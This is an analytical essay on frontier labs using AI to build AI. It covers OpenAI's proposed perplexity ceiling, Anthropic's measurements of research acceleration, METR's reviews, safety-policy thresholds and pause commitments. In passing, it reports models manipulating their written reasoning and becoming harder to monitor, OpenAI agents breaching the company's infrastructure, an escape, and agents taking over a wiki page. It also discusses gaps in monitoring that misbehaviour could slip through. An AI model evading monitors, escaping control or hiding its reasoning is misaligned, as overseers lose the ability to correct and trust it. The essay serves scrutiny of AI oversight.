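That method is becoming less reliable. Models can manipulate their written reasoning, and they are increasingly able to do without it, which Pachocki attributes to better pre-training. They also now mix this reasoning with tool use and messages to people and other AIs. OpenAI has to supervise many of these messages and actions, which makes it harder to separate them from the reasoning it wants to leave unsupervised. In Astra's system card, the document that describes the model's tests and safeguards, OpenAI confirms that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

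Pachocki concluded in September that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" but that broader interventions were also necessary. The proposed ceiling on capability is an attempt to describe one such intervention.

### Loss and perplexity

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes to measure how far a model has come by how well it predicts text. The measurement uses the base model, before any RL. It reads a text that it didn't see in training and, at each point, assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Loss is the average of the negative logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next:

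loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) ÷ n

A lower loss means better prediction. The right token adds 0.11 to the sum if the model gives it a probability of 90%, and 2.30 if the model gives it 10%. Perplexity is the same measurement on another scale, e raised to the power of the loss. It is the number of equally likely options that would leave a guesser as uncertain as the model. A model that always gave the right token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69 and a perplexity of 2, like someone calling a coin toss.

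OpenAI measures loss on its own internal code, which it keeps out of the training data. The Rupture Brief puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and reports that OpenAI's models began to resolve open problems in mathematics once the loss reached about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, these losses correspond to perplexities, or effective numbers of options, of 2.69 and 2.14. On this measure, a difference of only 0.55 separates an early chatbot from a model that does new mathematics.

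That is a narrow scale for such a large change, and it does not obviously measure anything like intelligence. Pachocki argues that AI developers use many methods, but that most of them harness the intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a predictor on a huge body of text. New and surprising abilities appear mainly when that process improves. The measure should also stay useful "regardless of the degree of automation of the development process", which matters if AI is going to do the research. A regulator who counted researchers, or even chips, could miss an AI that had found a much more efficient way to train its successor, but the successor's loss would still be lower.

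One weakness of a ceiling based on loss is that nobody can tell in advance which abilities will appear at a given loss. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when the loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70, or a perplexity of about 2, but admits to not knowing what they will be. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reproduces a comment in which Eliezer Yudkowsky complained that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on OpenAI's chart. A ceiling set this way would limit capability in general without targeting a known danger. It could still be sensible, because uncertainty about which abilities will appear is a good reason to go slowly.

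### The proposed ceiling

Pachocki proposes "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements", that developers would commit not to cross until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reaches a concrete milestone. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the key paragraph in full, including one example of such a milestone, a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Labs that reached a milestone could go on to the next limit, which would have its own milestone.

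Altman and Brockman took up the idea eight days later. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. In Constantin's summary, their two principles are that limits on how far AI may exceed people can loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow, and that a lab must show it has enough safeguards before it passes a threshold. Altman and Brockman call perplexity OpenAI's "closest approximation of model IQ", and they want the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

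They name no number for the first limit, no start date and no body to enforce it. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, found that Pachocki's essay also omits the level and the date. The range of 0.68 to 0.70 is a forecast of where new abilities will appear, not the missing limit. According to Davidmanheim, three people who defended the idea online soon explained that they weren't making a specific proposal. Leaving out specifics is fair in a first draft, and a number that OpenAI picked alone might have discouraged its rivals. But until somebody sets the number, no lab can either break the rule or comply with it.

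"A successor" to chain-of-thought monitoring also needs a clearer definition. Without one, a lab could build a new monitor and declare the milestone reached. A stricter version might require the monitor to catch a fixed share of planted misbehaviour in tests that outsiders design. Zach Stein-Perlman, who commented on Davidmanheim's post, doubts that anyone knows how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume, or will find out soon. If he is right, a milestone that required such evidence could hold labs back for a very long time, and they would be under great pressure to choose an easier one.

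### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, replied to Pachocki's article on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, called the article a valuable contribution, and agreed with its purpose, writing that "we must avoid recursive self-improvement without human oversight". He also thinks loss is an excellent research tool, but he disagrees with Pachocki about whether it can serve as a limit.

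Loss figures from different labs are not comparable. Each lab measures loss on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. Labs also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two labs' models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 100. If the first lab splits the passage into 100 tokens and the second splits it into 125, their losses per token are 1.00 and 0.80, and the second lab's model looks far more advanced. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so a common limit on loss per token would stop Anthropic first. Dividing total loss by the number of characters would fix the token problem, but labs would still need to agree on a shared test text and keep it out of everyone's training data. For now, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), only the slopes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

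A more serious problem is that loss doesn't measure anything a model gains after pre-training. Kaplan illustrates this with Anthropic's internal capability index, on which a higher score means a more capable model. The losses and scores below are as oaoage reports them, and the perplexities are calculated from the losses.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 2.47 | 127 |
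| o1 | 0.904 | 2.47 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 2.46 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 2.40 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have the same loss, but o1 scores 15.5 points higher on the capability index. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four models but scores 12 points below o3. Anthropic's models show the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have nearly the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140. Don't Worry About the Vase interprets OpenAI's chart similarly, saying that pre-training improved little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, so nearly all of the company's progress in that time came from later stages. A ceiling set just below GPT-4's loss in 2023 would hardly have affected most of the models that followed.

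A cap on improving pre-training could also lead labs to put more effort into RL, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". Pachocki's September essay gives a reason to take the warning seriously, because the motivated reasoning it describes arises when a lab trains a model too hard on difficult goals. Labs could also game the cap, since they can raise or lower the measured loss by changing the mix of training data or the format of the test. A lab near the limit could make its model look slightly worse at predicting code without giving up the abilities it cares about.

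*Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) supports a good reply to part of this. It collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing any reasoning down, which makes them harder to monitor. A cap on pre-training would then limit one of the things that weakens monitoring, even if capability kept rising by other routes. The cap would make more sense as a way to protect monitoring than as a general measure of intelligence, which is how OpenAI presents it. Even as protection for monitoring it would be incomplete, because draganover also finds that changes to a model's architecture can further strengthen its unwritten reasoning.

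Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* examines open-weight reasoning models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability rose 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If the same held for the leading labs, a perfect cap on perplexity would at best cut the pace of progress to about half. Ivanov is not sure that it would hold, particularly once labs had every incentive to find gains elsewhere. Half speed would still be a large slowdown, but far short of the "stopping point" that Pachocki called for in an interview published on 7 December.

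Kaplan would rather use several measures together: overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. The last is the closest to what worries people about recursive self-improvement, but it is also the hardest to measure, as OpenAI's attempts with agent-workdays show.

### Whether the ceiling would stop the 2028 target

OpenAI could reach a ceiling well before March 2028. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year. At the newer rate, loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months and to 0.68 in about six. At the older rate, the same declines would take 2.7 and 3.6 years. If the acceleration lasts, OpenAI should by about mid-2027 enter the range where Pachocki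 expects transformative abilities. The estimate is based on a few recent models, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve comes partly from how OpenAI measured the loss.

The ceiling limits how well a base model predicts text, so reaching it would not necessarily stop OpenAI from building its automated researcher. With a first limit at 0.70, OpenAI could hold its base model at 0.71 and use RL to train it to choose experiments, run them and judge the results. The jump from GPT-4o to o1 suggests how much RL can add. A cap based on perplexity alone might therefore delay the 2028 target without ruling it out. Whether the full proposal would go further depends on the "other measurements", which OpenAI has not specified.

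Stein-Perlman objects that even a tight limit on models would let AI research continue. Labs would keep finding better algorithms during the pause, and capability could rise suddenly when the limit was lifted or somebody stole the algorithms. Stein-Perlman would prefer to cap computing power or make labs wait before deploying new models.

The ceiling and the target also depend on each other. Labs could pass the ceiling only after a breakthrough in monitoring or understanding AI. But Pachocki thinks a theory of how trained values generalise is unlikely to come soon "without the help of more powerful AI", and that help is part of the reason OpenAI wants the automated researcher. If the breakthrough requires AI above the ceiling, labs will have to stay below it or weaken the condition. If AI below the ceiling is enough, the proposal is more attractive, because labs could automate safety research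 without first building something more dangerous. OpenAI hasn't said which it expects.

Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because "it is the only way to remain at the frontier", though he denies that a great acceleration is the right choice for the research community as a whole. If every lab agreed to stop at the same level of capability, OpenAI would have much less reason to fear falling behind, which could make its 2028 target less urgent. But OpenAI does not make that date depend on such an agreement in either of the texts it published in September.

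### The five questions

In July, OpenAI paused RL on its newest models meant for release. In August it paused the use of Astra outside secure environments, and in September it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models. Its proposed ceiling on capability doesn't restrict anything yet. If labs adopted it, it would forbid base models below a certain loss, which is a narrower prohibition than the phrase "limits on superintelligence" suggests.

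OpenAI decided when each pause began, and it hasn't published any conditions that had to be met before the July pause could end. The pauses responded to things that had already happened or come to light, namely an attack, early evidence of a dangerous capability, and an escape. A ceiling would be an improvement because it would stop a lab before anything went wrong. It would also take part of the decision away from any one company, but only if the labs agree on the milestone and someone outside them judges whether they have reached it.

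OpenAI had the chips and models to keep training in July, but it gave up about two weeks of RL on its most valuable products. This is better evidence of restraint than any of its statements about 2028. It was still a fairly easy test, because a company that finds its own agents inside its infrastructure has to shut them out for its own protection, whatever it thinks about humanity's future. The August rules were probably a smaller sacrifice, given how easily the computing power moved elsewhere. OpenAI has so far given up only secrecy for the proposed ceiling, by showing its competitors how its pre-training is going.

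Outsiders must rely on OpenAI for most of this information. The company published dates and figures for July and August, which it was not required to do, but no independent body confirmed them. Kahn reports that evidence emerged in early September of another incident, in which OpenAI agents took over a page on a German wiki, and that the company had failed to disclose it. The Rupture Brief points out that the ceiling would be even harder to check if each lab scored itself on private code. Kaplan's reply suggests placing outside evaluators inside the labs, which would be a partial remedy.

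There is some evidence on both sides about whether the commitments hold under pressure. OpenAI paused training twice within about three months, and it says it lost ground to competitors the second time. But it also released Astra knowing that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor. It added monitoring for misbehaviour whenever outside customers' copies of Astra use tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". In September OpenAI alone decided whether that was enough, a question that would also have arisen under a rule that labs must not advance while monitoring gets worse.

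## Anthropic's reports on Claude's part in building Claude

Anthropic published its own account of AI doing AI research in June 2026, three months before OpenAI's. In *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark reported how much of the work Claude already does, how well it does research, and what the company might do if AI began to build its own successors. Their timeline labels full automation "20XX?" instead of giving a date. Anthropic's safety policy also includes a threshold for automated research, which OpenAI's 2028 target lacks. By November some outside experts thought Anthropic's models had probably crossed it.

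### Code and productivity

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its shared codebase. The share had been in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code. State of AI's *No, 80% of Anthropic's Engineers Haven't Moved to Agents* (2026) corrects a popular post that mistook this figure for a share of engineers. The share of code is a poor guide to productivity. In 2025 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even with AI writing 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

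The typical Anthropic engineer merged 8 times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, and one of its examples shows why. In April 2026 Claude shipped over 800 fixes that made a class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic lists these fixes among work that nobody would otherwise have done, so they made its system more reliable without saving four years of anyone's time.

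A survey from March 2026 avoids this problem. Anthropic asked 130 people from its research teams how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, its best model that spring, compared with no AI. It told them to consider only projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was about 4 times as much. However, such estimates can be badly wrong. In a METR trial, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. Anthropic expects the true gain in March was somewhat below 4 times.

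Claude also checks much of this work. An automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they enter the codebase, and Anthropic estimates that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Another Claude judges whether coding sessions succeed. By its judgments, the success rate on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. People still review code, but they have trouble keeping up. One employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". This is only one person's account, but a company that promises human control needs staff who can follow what their agents have done.

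### Running experiments and choosing them

Anthropic gives every new model the same task before release. The model receives code that trains a small AI model and has to make that code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. It rewrites the code, times it and tries again. Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

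The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how wasteful the starting code was. Anthropic's engineers have presumably removed most of the waste from the code for their real training runs, which are very expensive, so the result does not mean that Claude can make those runs 52 times faster. But the comparison between models is fair, since they all started from the same code. It shows that the models have improved very quickly at reaching a goal that somebody else has set and a computer can check.

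Choosing what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic looked at sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, and found 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour. Suppose a training run keeps crashing, and the researcher spends two hours checking the data before discovering that a faulty machine was to blame. Anthropic would cut the record off just before the researcher turned to the data, show a model everything up to that point, and ask what it would do next. A separate Claude, which can see how the whole session turned out, would then judge whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

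Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64%. These results don't show that Claude has better research judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because Anthropic chose moments when the researchers had made mistakes, which made it fairly easy to suggest something better.

In a footnote, Anthropic reports a second test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. There the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. This is some reassurance that the Claude judge doesn't simply favour Claude. It also allows a rough calculation of how the model would do on a mixture of moments. If a share *p* of them were human mistakes and the rest were strong moves, the model would win

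0.64 × *p* + 0.20 × (1 − *p*)

of the comparisons. With one mistake in every five moments, it would win about 29%. To win half, it would need researchers to be making mistakes at about 68% of the moments. The calculation leaves out all the middling decisions, and it assumes that the 20% applies to Mythos Preview in particular, so it is only a guide. But it suggests that in spring 2026 Claude was more useful as a second opinion than as a replacement for the researcher.

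Anthropic treats the result as an early sign that the gap in judgement is closing, and the rise from 51% to 64% supports that. It also argues that judgement may matter less than people think, since most progress comes from long series of ordinary experiments. If so, Claude could speed up research a lot even if it never learns to choose goals well.

### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, a September 2026 post, introduced an index of how much of the company's research Claude does. By this measure, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means level 4 on Epoch AI's scale of 0 to 5, at which a person only supervises.

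IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the post, explains the method. Anthropic sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from its internal work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026. It organised them into a tree of 542 categories, 378 of them in the most detailed tier. Claude then investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks in each category, and a separate Claude assigned an automation level. More than 90% of the work was rated level 3 or higher, and none was rated level 5, full automation.

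This is more systematic than an employee survey, and it covers all of the company's research instead of only its code. But a model is rating how much models do, and the result depends on the cutoffs between the scale's levels. If most tasks were just below level 4 in February and Claude then became slightly better at all of them, the share that Claude "leads" would jump even though the work had changed little. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the forecaster Benjamin Todd, who extrapolates Anthropic's data to near full automation by the end of 2027. The data are a shaky basis for that forecast because the share can jump after a small improvement, and the remaining tasks may also be the hardest.

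Anthropic's figures on supervision are more informative about human control. In August one monitoring system checked over a billion decisions by AI agents before they took effect and blocked about 0.002% of them. A second system examines finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. People review the 50 or so with the highest priority, about one in 2,000. That may be enough if the automated ranking is good, but if the ranking misses a new kind of misbehaviour, the reviewers are unlikely ever to see it.

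### Outside estimates of the speed-up

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what 8 times as much code implies about research. Kwa used a standard economic formula in which research output depends on code and on everything else researchers do, such as thinking and discussing results. If researchers spent half their time on code before AI, and AI helps with nothing else, the formula gives

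uplift = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Each researcher would then achieve as much as one working 2.8 times faster. This estimate depends little on whether extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. If code is a poor substitute, researchers will have moved their time to other tasks, so AI must have made coding enormously faster for them to produce 8 times as much. A much smaller speed-up explains the same amount of code if it is a good substitute, because researchers will then have spent nearly all their time coding. Kwa found that the uplift stayed between about 2.75 and 3.1 across a wide range of assumptions.

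The weak point is the figure of 8, because AI may use more lines to do the same job. In METR's earlier trial, programmers with AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code per task, though that estimate was very uncertain. Correcting for this lowers the uplift to about 2. Researchers also write code that they barely need, partly because writing it has become fun. Kwa's central estimate of the uplift is about 2.5. Nate Rush, Kwa's colleague at METR, thinks this estimate relies too much on one metric. He suggests that the real increase in useful code could be closer to 2.5 times than 8 times, which would give an uplift of only about 1.6 under the same formula.

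Research also needs computing power, so it speeds up less than the researchers do. Kwa cites Ryan Greenblatt's rule of thumb that the overall speed-up is the researchers' uplift raised to the power of 0.55. By that rule, an uplift of 2.5 would make research about 1.7 times as fast, and the employees' own estimate of 4 would make it 2.1 times as fast.

METR then examined the question from inside Anthropic, where its staff worked for eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 people and studying internal data. METR took no payment. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence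 interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Much of this depends on models the public hasn't seen. Mowshowitz reports that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from other companies lowered the figure to 1.4. METR says that drop may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

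The figure of 1.9 compares Anthropic's pace of research with its own earlier pace, not with what the pace would be without AI. METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, which would attribute 0.72 of the 0.9 increase to AI and 0.18 to other causes. Without AI's contribution, the pace would have been 1.18 times the old one, so AI would have made research about 1.6 times faster (1.9 ÷ 1.18). The true factor could be higher, because Anthropic's researchers already had some help from AI in the earlier period.

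| Source | Comparison | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Code merged per engineer, spring 2026 against 2024 | 8 |
| Anthropic | Staff estimates of their output with and without AI, March 2026 | about 4 |
| Kwa | A researcher's output with and without coding agents, spring 2026 | about 2.5 |
| Bot Mutiny, on METR's estimate | Growth in capability scores after October 2025 against before | 1.9 |

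The factors shrink as the measurements get closer to actual progress in AI. Even so, a factor of 1.9 means that one year now brings about as much progress as two years did before. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. So far the gain comes mainly from AI helping researchers. Globaia reports that METR found AI can't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of model training, although researchers see "signs of life".

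Readers have to take part of this on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the assessors found most informative. The company wanted to withhold anything that could speed up its competitors. That reason is sensible, and pro-human if it slows the race, but the redactions also let the company decide how much of the case against it the public can read. Mowshowitz adds that they cover METR's analysis of bottlenecks, so nobody outside can judge how solid its conclusion is.

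### The threshold in Anthropic's safety policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy names abilities that would make a model more dangerous and sets out how the company will respond to them. In the first version, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause the training of stronger models if its safety measures did not keep up with their abilities. The threshold for automated research was at first the ability to do the whole job of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic.

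Early in 2026 Anthropic loosened the promise, so that whether it had to stop over a dangerous ability now depended partly on what its rivals did. Kaplan told TIME magazine that it wouldn't help anyone for Anthropic to stop training while its competitors raced ahead. He may be right, but competition was already fierce when the company first made the promise, and a promise to stop is only useful if it holds when rivals keep going.

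The company still had to decide whether its models had reached the threshold. Most of its tests of autonomous work had become too easy to be informative, so for Claude Opus 4.6, in February, it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found serious faults in the survey. Employees rated how likely Opus 4.6 was to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months, and the lowest answer they could give was "Unlikely", defined as under 50%. Someone who put the chance at 45% therefore had to give the same answer as someone who put it at zero. Five of the 16 at first gave a higher answer, and Anthropic then messaged them to clarify what they meant. Four changed their answers and one never directly answered the question, yet Anthropic wrote that no participant thought the model met the threshold.

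METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests and the months the model had already been in public use. It also objected to the idea behind the threshold, arguing that AI could speed up research dramatically without fully replacing anyone if it did all the coding, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction.

By April Anthropic was also tracking whether AI had doubled the speed of the company's overall progress. In the system card for Mythos Preview, which Kwa quotes, it said the gain from AI was "well short of" a sustained doubling. This measure addresses METR's objection, because research could double in speed long before AI worked alone. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that by August the company had replaced its simple threshold definitions with more detailed ones. More detail can make a threshold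 easier to check, but a company invites suspicion when it rewrites its thresholds as its models approach them.

A doubling may also come late. By Greenblatt's rule of thumb, research as a whole doubles in speed only when each researcher works about 3.5 times faster, which Kwa thinks would require AI to do over 90% of the coding. The doubling also excludes growth in computing power. Kwa calculates that if Anthropic's computing power grew eightfold in two years, its progress could become about 5 times faster before the company crossed the threshold.

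Anthropic said in an August report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). The company was less certain in the report's confidential version, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). There it put its central estimate of the speedup just below 2 and said this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version, and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

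METR's reviewers agreed in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but they found it plausible that those models had already crossed the policy's early warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, also of METR, went further in a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, writing that the company seemed to have already passed the policy's "dramatic acceleration" threshold.

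Whether that is right depends on what Anthropic has to double. If it is Anthropic's own earlier pace, 1.9 is within the margin of error of 2. If AI has to cause the whole doubling, as the April wording suggests, METR's figures point to about 1.6. Nobody can measure this number to within a third, so the threshold is a poor trigger for any serious decision, and it leaves the decision to whoever interprets the number.

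Crossing this threshold would not necessarily make Anthropic stop training. In February it wrote that if it became less confident that its model couldn't automate research, its risk reports would have to be more comprehensive. Fuller reports are useful because they give METR and the public more to examine. But Anthropic first promised to stop training at this threshold, and its main obligation now is to explain why training can continue.

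### Three futures and an offer to slow down

In their June report, Favaro and Clark describe three possible futures. In the first, progress stalls because research judgement can't be trained into models or because chips and electricity run short. They think this is unlikely, since every ability they can measure has kept improving. Even if it happens, they expect large changes, with a company of 100 people doing the work of 1,000. They think the second future, supervised automation, is probably coming, and that 100 people would then do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000.

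The third is full recursive self-improvement. People would then spend most of their effort checking a "virtual lab" run by AI systems, and only computing power and the discovery of better algorithms would limit its speed. Favaro and Clark are least certain about alignment in this future. They suggest that in one of the better outcomes, the models might be wise enough to halt development themselves if they could not solve alignment. That would be welcome, but the decision to stop would have passed from people to the systems they were worried about.

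Anthropic thinks the world should have the option of slowing down. If there were systems for verifying a slowdown, it writes, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so too. Those systems still have to be built, and Anthropic has said only what it expects to do, without committing to it.

It argues that a pause by one lab would change who is in front without making the world safer. If Anthropic stopped alone, less careful companies could catch up and set the standard, and its pause wouldn't create the international discussion that is missing. This argument has some force, because a company that stopped training would also lose the customers, staff and influence it might have used to make its rivals behave better.

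But the argument works better against long pauses than short ones. Suppose Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival. If it paused for two months, it would still be ahead, and the most advanced model in the world would arrive later. A rival would take over only if the pause were longer than Anthropic's lead. Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model is allowed to help build the next one is a short pause. OpenAI's halts in July and September suggest that a lab can stop some of its most important training for a while and remain competitive.

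Another drawback of the argument is that every lab can use it. If two labs each promise to stop once the other has verifiably stopped, and neither can verify what the other is doing, both can keep training for years without breaking their word. Favaro and Clark explain why verification might take so long. A training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo, its ingredients have many innocent uses, and a lab that cheated could take the lead. The trust and machinery needed for arms-control treaties took decades to build, and they write that "We don't have that long". On Anthropic's own account, then, the conditions of its offer may well be met too late, or never.

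The offer still has some value. If each lab would prefer a joint slowdown to a race, and races only because it fears being the only one to stop, then good verification would be enough to end the race, and it helps for labs to say in advance that they would slow down. Critics can also hold Anthropic to the offer. Meanwhile, Anthropic can help build the verification systems. It has promised to research them, and it plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations the same kind of access as its own risk teams. This part of the offer takes effort now and doesn't depend on anyone else.

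### The charge of marketing

BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* pointed out that the June report appeared soon after Anthropic confidentially filed to go public, and that the company had built its brand around safety. A report that Claude is superhuman at some research tasks could attract investors, and so could a warning about how powerful it may become. State of AI notes that many people also saw Anthropic's refusal to stop alone as self-serving. The report's layout gives the critics some support, since the flattering 64% is in the main text with its own chart while the 20% is in a footnote.

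However, Anthropic itself stated in that footnote that its figures of 8 and 4 were probably too high, and METR's investigation later confirmed that the acceleration was real. The August report also counts against the charge. A company that wanted to impress investors would have announced that its research was going twice as fast, but Anthropic publicly said that it wasn't, while privately admitting that it might be. That caution could have been honest. But by then Anthropic also had a reason to understate its figures, because the closer it came to a doubling, the more it had to explain under its own policy. Since it had incentives both to overstate and to understate the speedup, there is good reason to rely on outside measurements instead of guessing the company's motives.

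### Putting the five questions to the threshold and the offer

The threshold now rules out very little, because Anthropic may cross it and carry on training if it makes a good enough case that the risks are acceptable. The offer would restrict more, since it covers the training of frontier models in general, but only temporarily. As worded, it leaves Anthropic free to build AI that builds AI once the pause is over.

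Anthropic decides whether it has reached the threshold, using a measure it has changed as its models improved. METR disagreed publicly but had no power to make the company do anything. The offer depends on rivals and on verification systems that don't exist, and Anthropic doesn't say who would decide that enough other labs had slowed down.

Neither one has visibly made Anthropic give up any training. A longer risk report takes some staff time, which is a small sacrifice compared with delaying a model. Anthropic's biggest sacrifice has been to open its records to METR for eleven weeks and let METR publish an unwelcome conclusion.

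Anthropic does better on outside checks than on the other questions, and it has improved during the year. When METR reviewed the February report, Anthropic could veto publication, though it removed nothing. For the November assessments, Anthropic could only redact, and METR could disclose any redactions and say whether the missing evidence mattered. Anthropic can still refuse to be inspected, however.

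In early 2026, when rivals were pressing and its models were getting closer to automating research, Anthropic changed its promise to stop. It did so openly and gave its reason, which is better than quietly breaking the promise. But the June offer rests on the same reasoning about competitors, and the pressure to find another exception would be greatest when the other labs had stopped and Anthropic could take the lead by continuing.

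## Anthropic's 14-day wait before a new model may help build the next

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised a first step that did not depend on what rivals did, unlike the company's June offer to slow down. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process could outrun people's ability to understand and control the systems, and concluded that companies must pursue it "very carefully, if at all".

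The words "if at all" allow for a refusal, but Amodei didn't propose one. He wrote that "pacing does not mean halting model training or technical progress", and asked companies to take enough time to make their models safe while outside evaluators confirm that they do. He had seen little point in slowing down in 2023, when models were too simple for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can deceive, cheat and attack computers, so researchers can learn from them. Amodei thought the risk would fall greatly if a slowdown gave researchers "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities, and they used it to work on alignment.

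Anthropic acted alone in admitting embedded evaluators, outside assessors with access like an employee's. Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* that they now come from METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. On 30 November Amodei announced several more measures, including a 14-day wait before a new model may help build its successors.

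### What the wait forbids

In his November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still called a pause in AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from AI, and believes that people can build it safely. But he also wrote that full RSI would be "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company, and presented the 14-day wait as a small first step towards a speed limit that would prevent it.

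Anthropic has committed to a wait of 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier of capabilities". During the wait it will not use the new model for "research aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models" (quoted in Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*). It can use the model for safety and security work straight away, according to Parekh's (2026) newsletter article, *AI*.

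Suppose Anthropic finishes training a model on 1 March. A researcher looking for a more efficient way to train the next Claude must use the previous model until 15 March. A colleague investigating whether the new model lies can use it from the first day, and so can an engineer checking the company's network for security holes. This exemption makes sense because Anthropic has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems, and its models found many of them.

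The two kinds of work overlap, though. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably is safety research, but it also makes the model more useful. Someone at Anthropic has to decide how to classify such a project.

The wording is also unclear about which models count and when the wait starts. "The frontier" could mean the best model anywhere or the best model at Anthropic. If it means the best model anywhere, the wait would not apply to a new Claude that was better than the last one but worse than a rival's model. Labs also save versions of a model during training, called checkpoints. A late checkpoint may be almost as capable as the finished model, but a rule about the days "after training" doesn't literally cover it. Anthropic presumably doesn't intend to use that loophole, but a stricter rule would close it.

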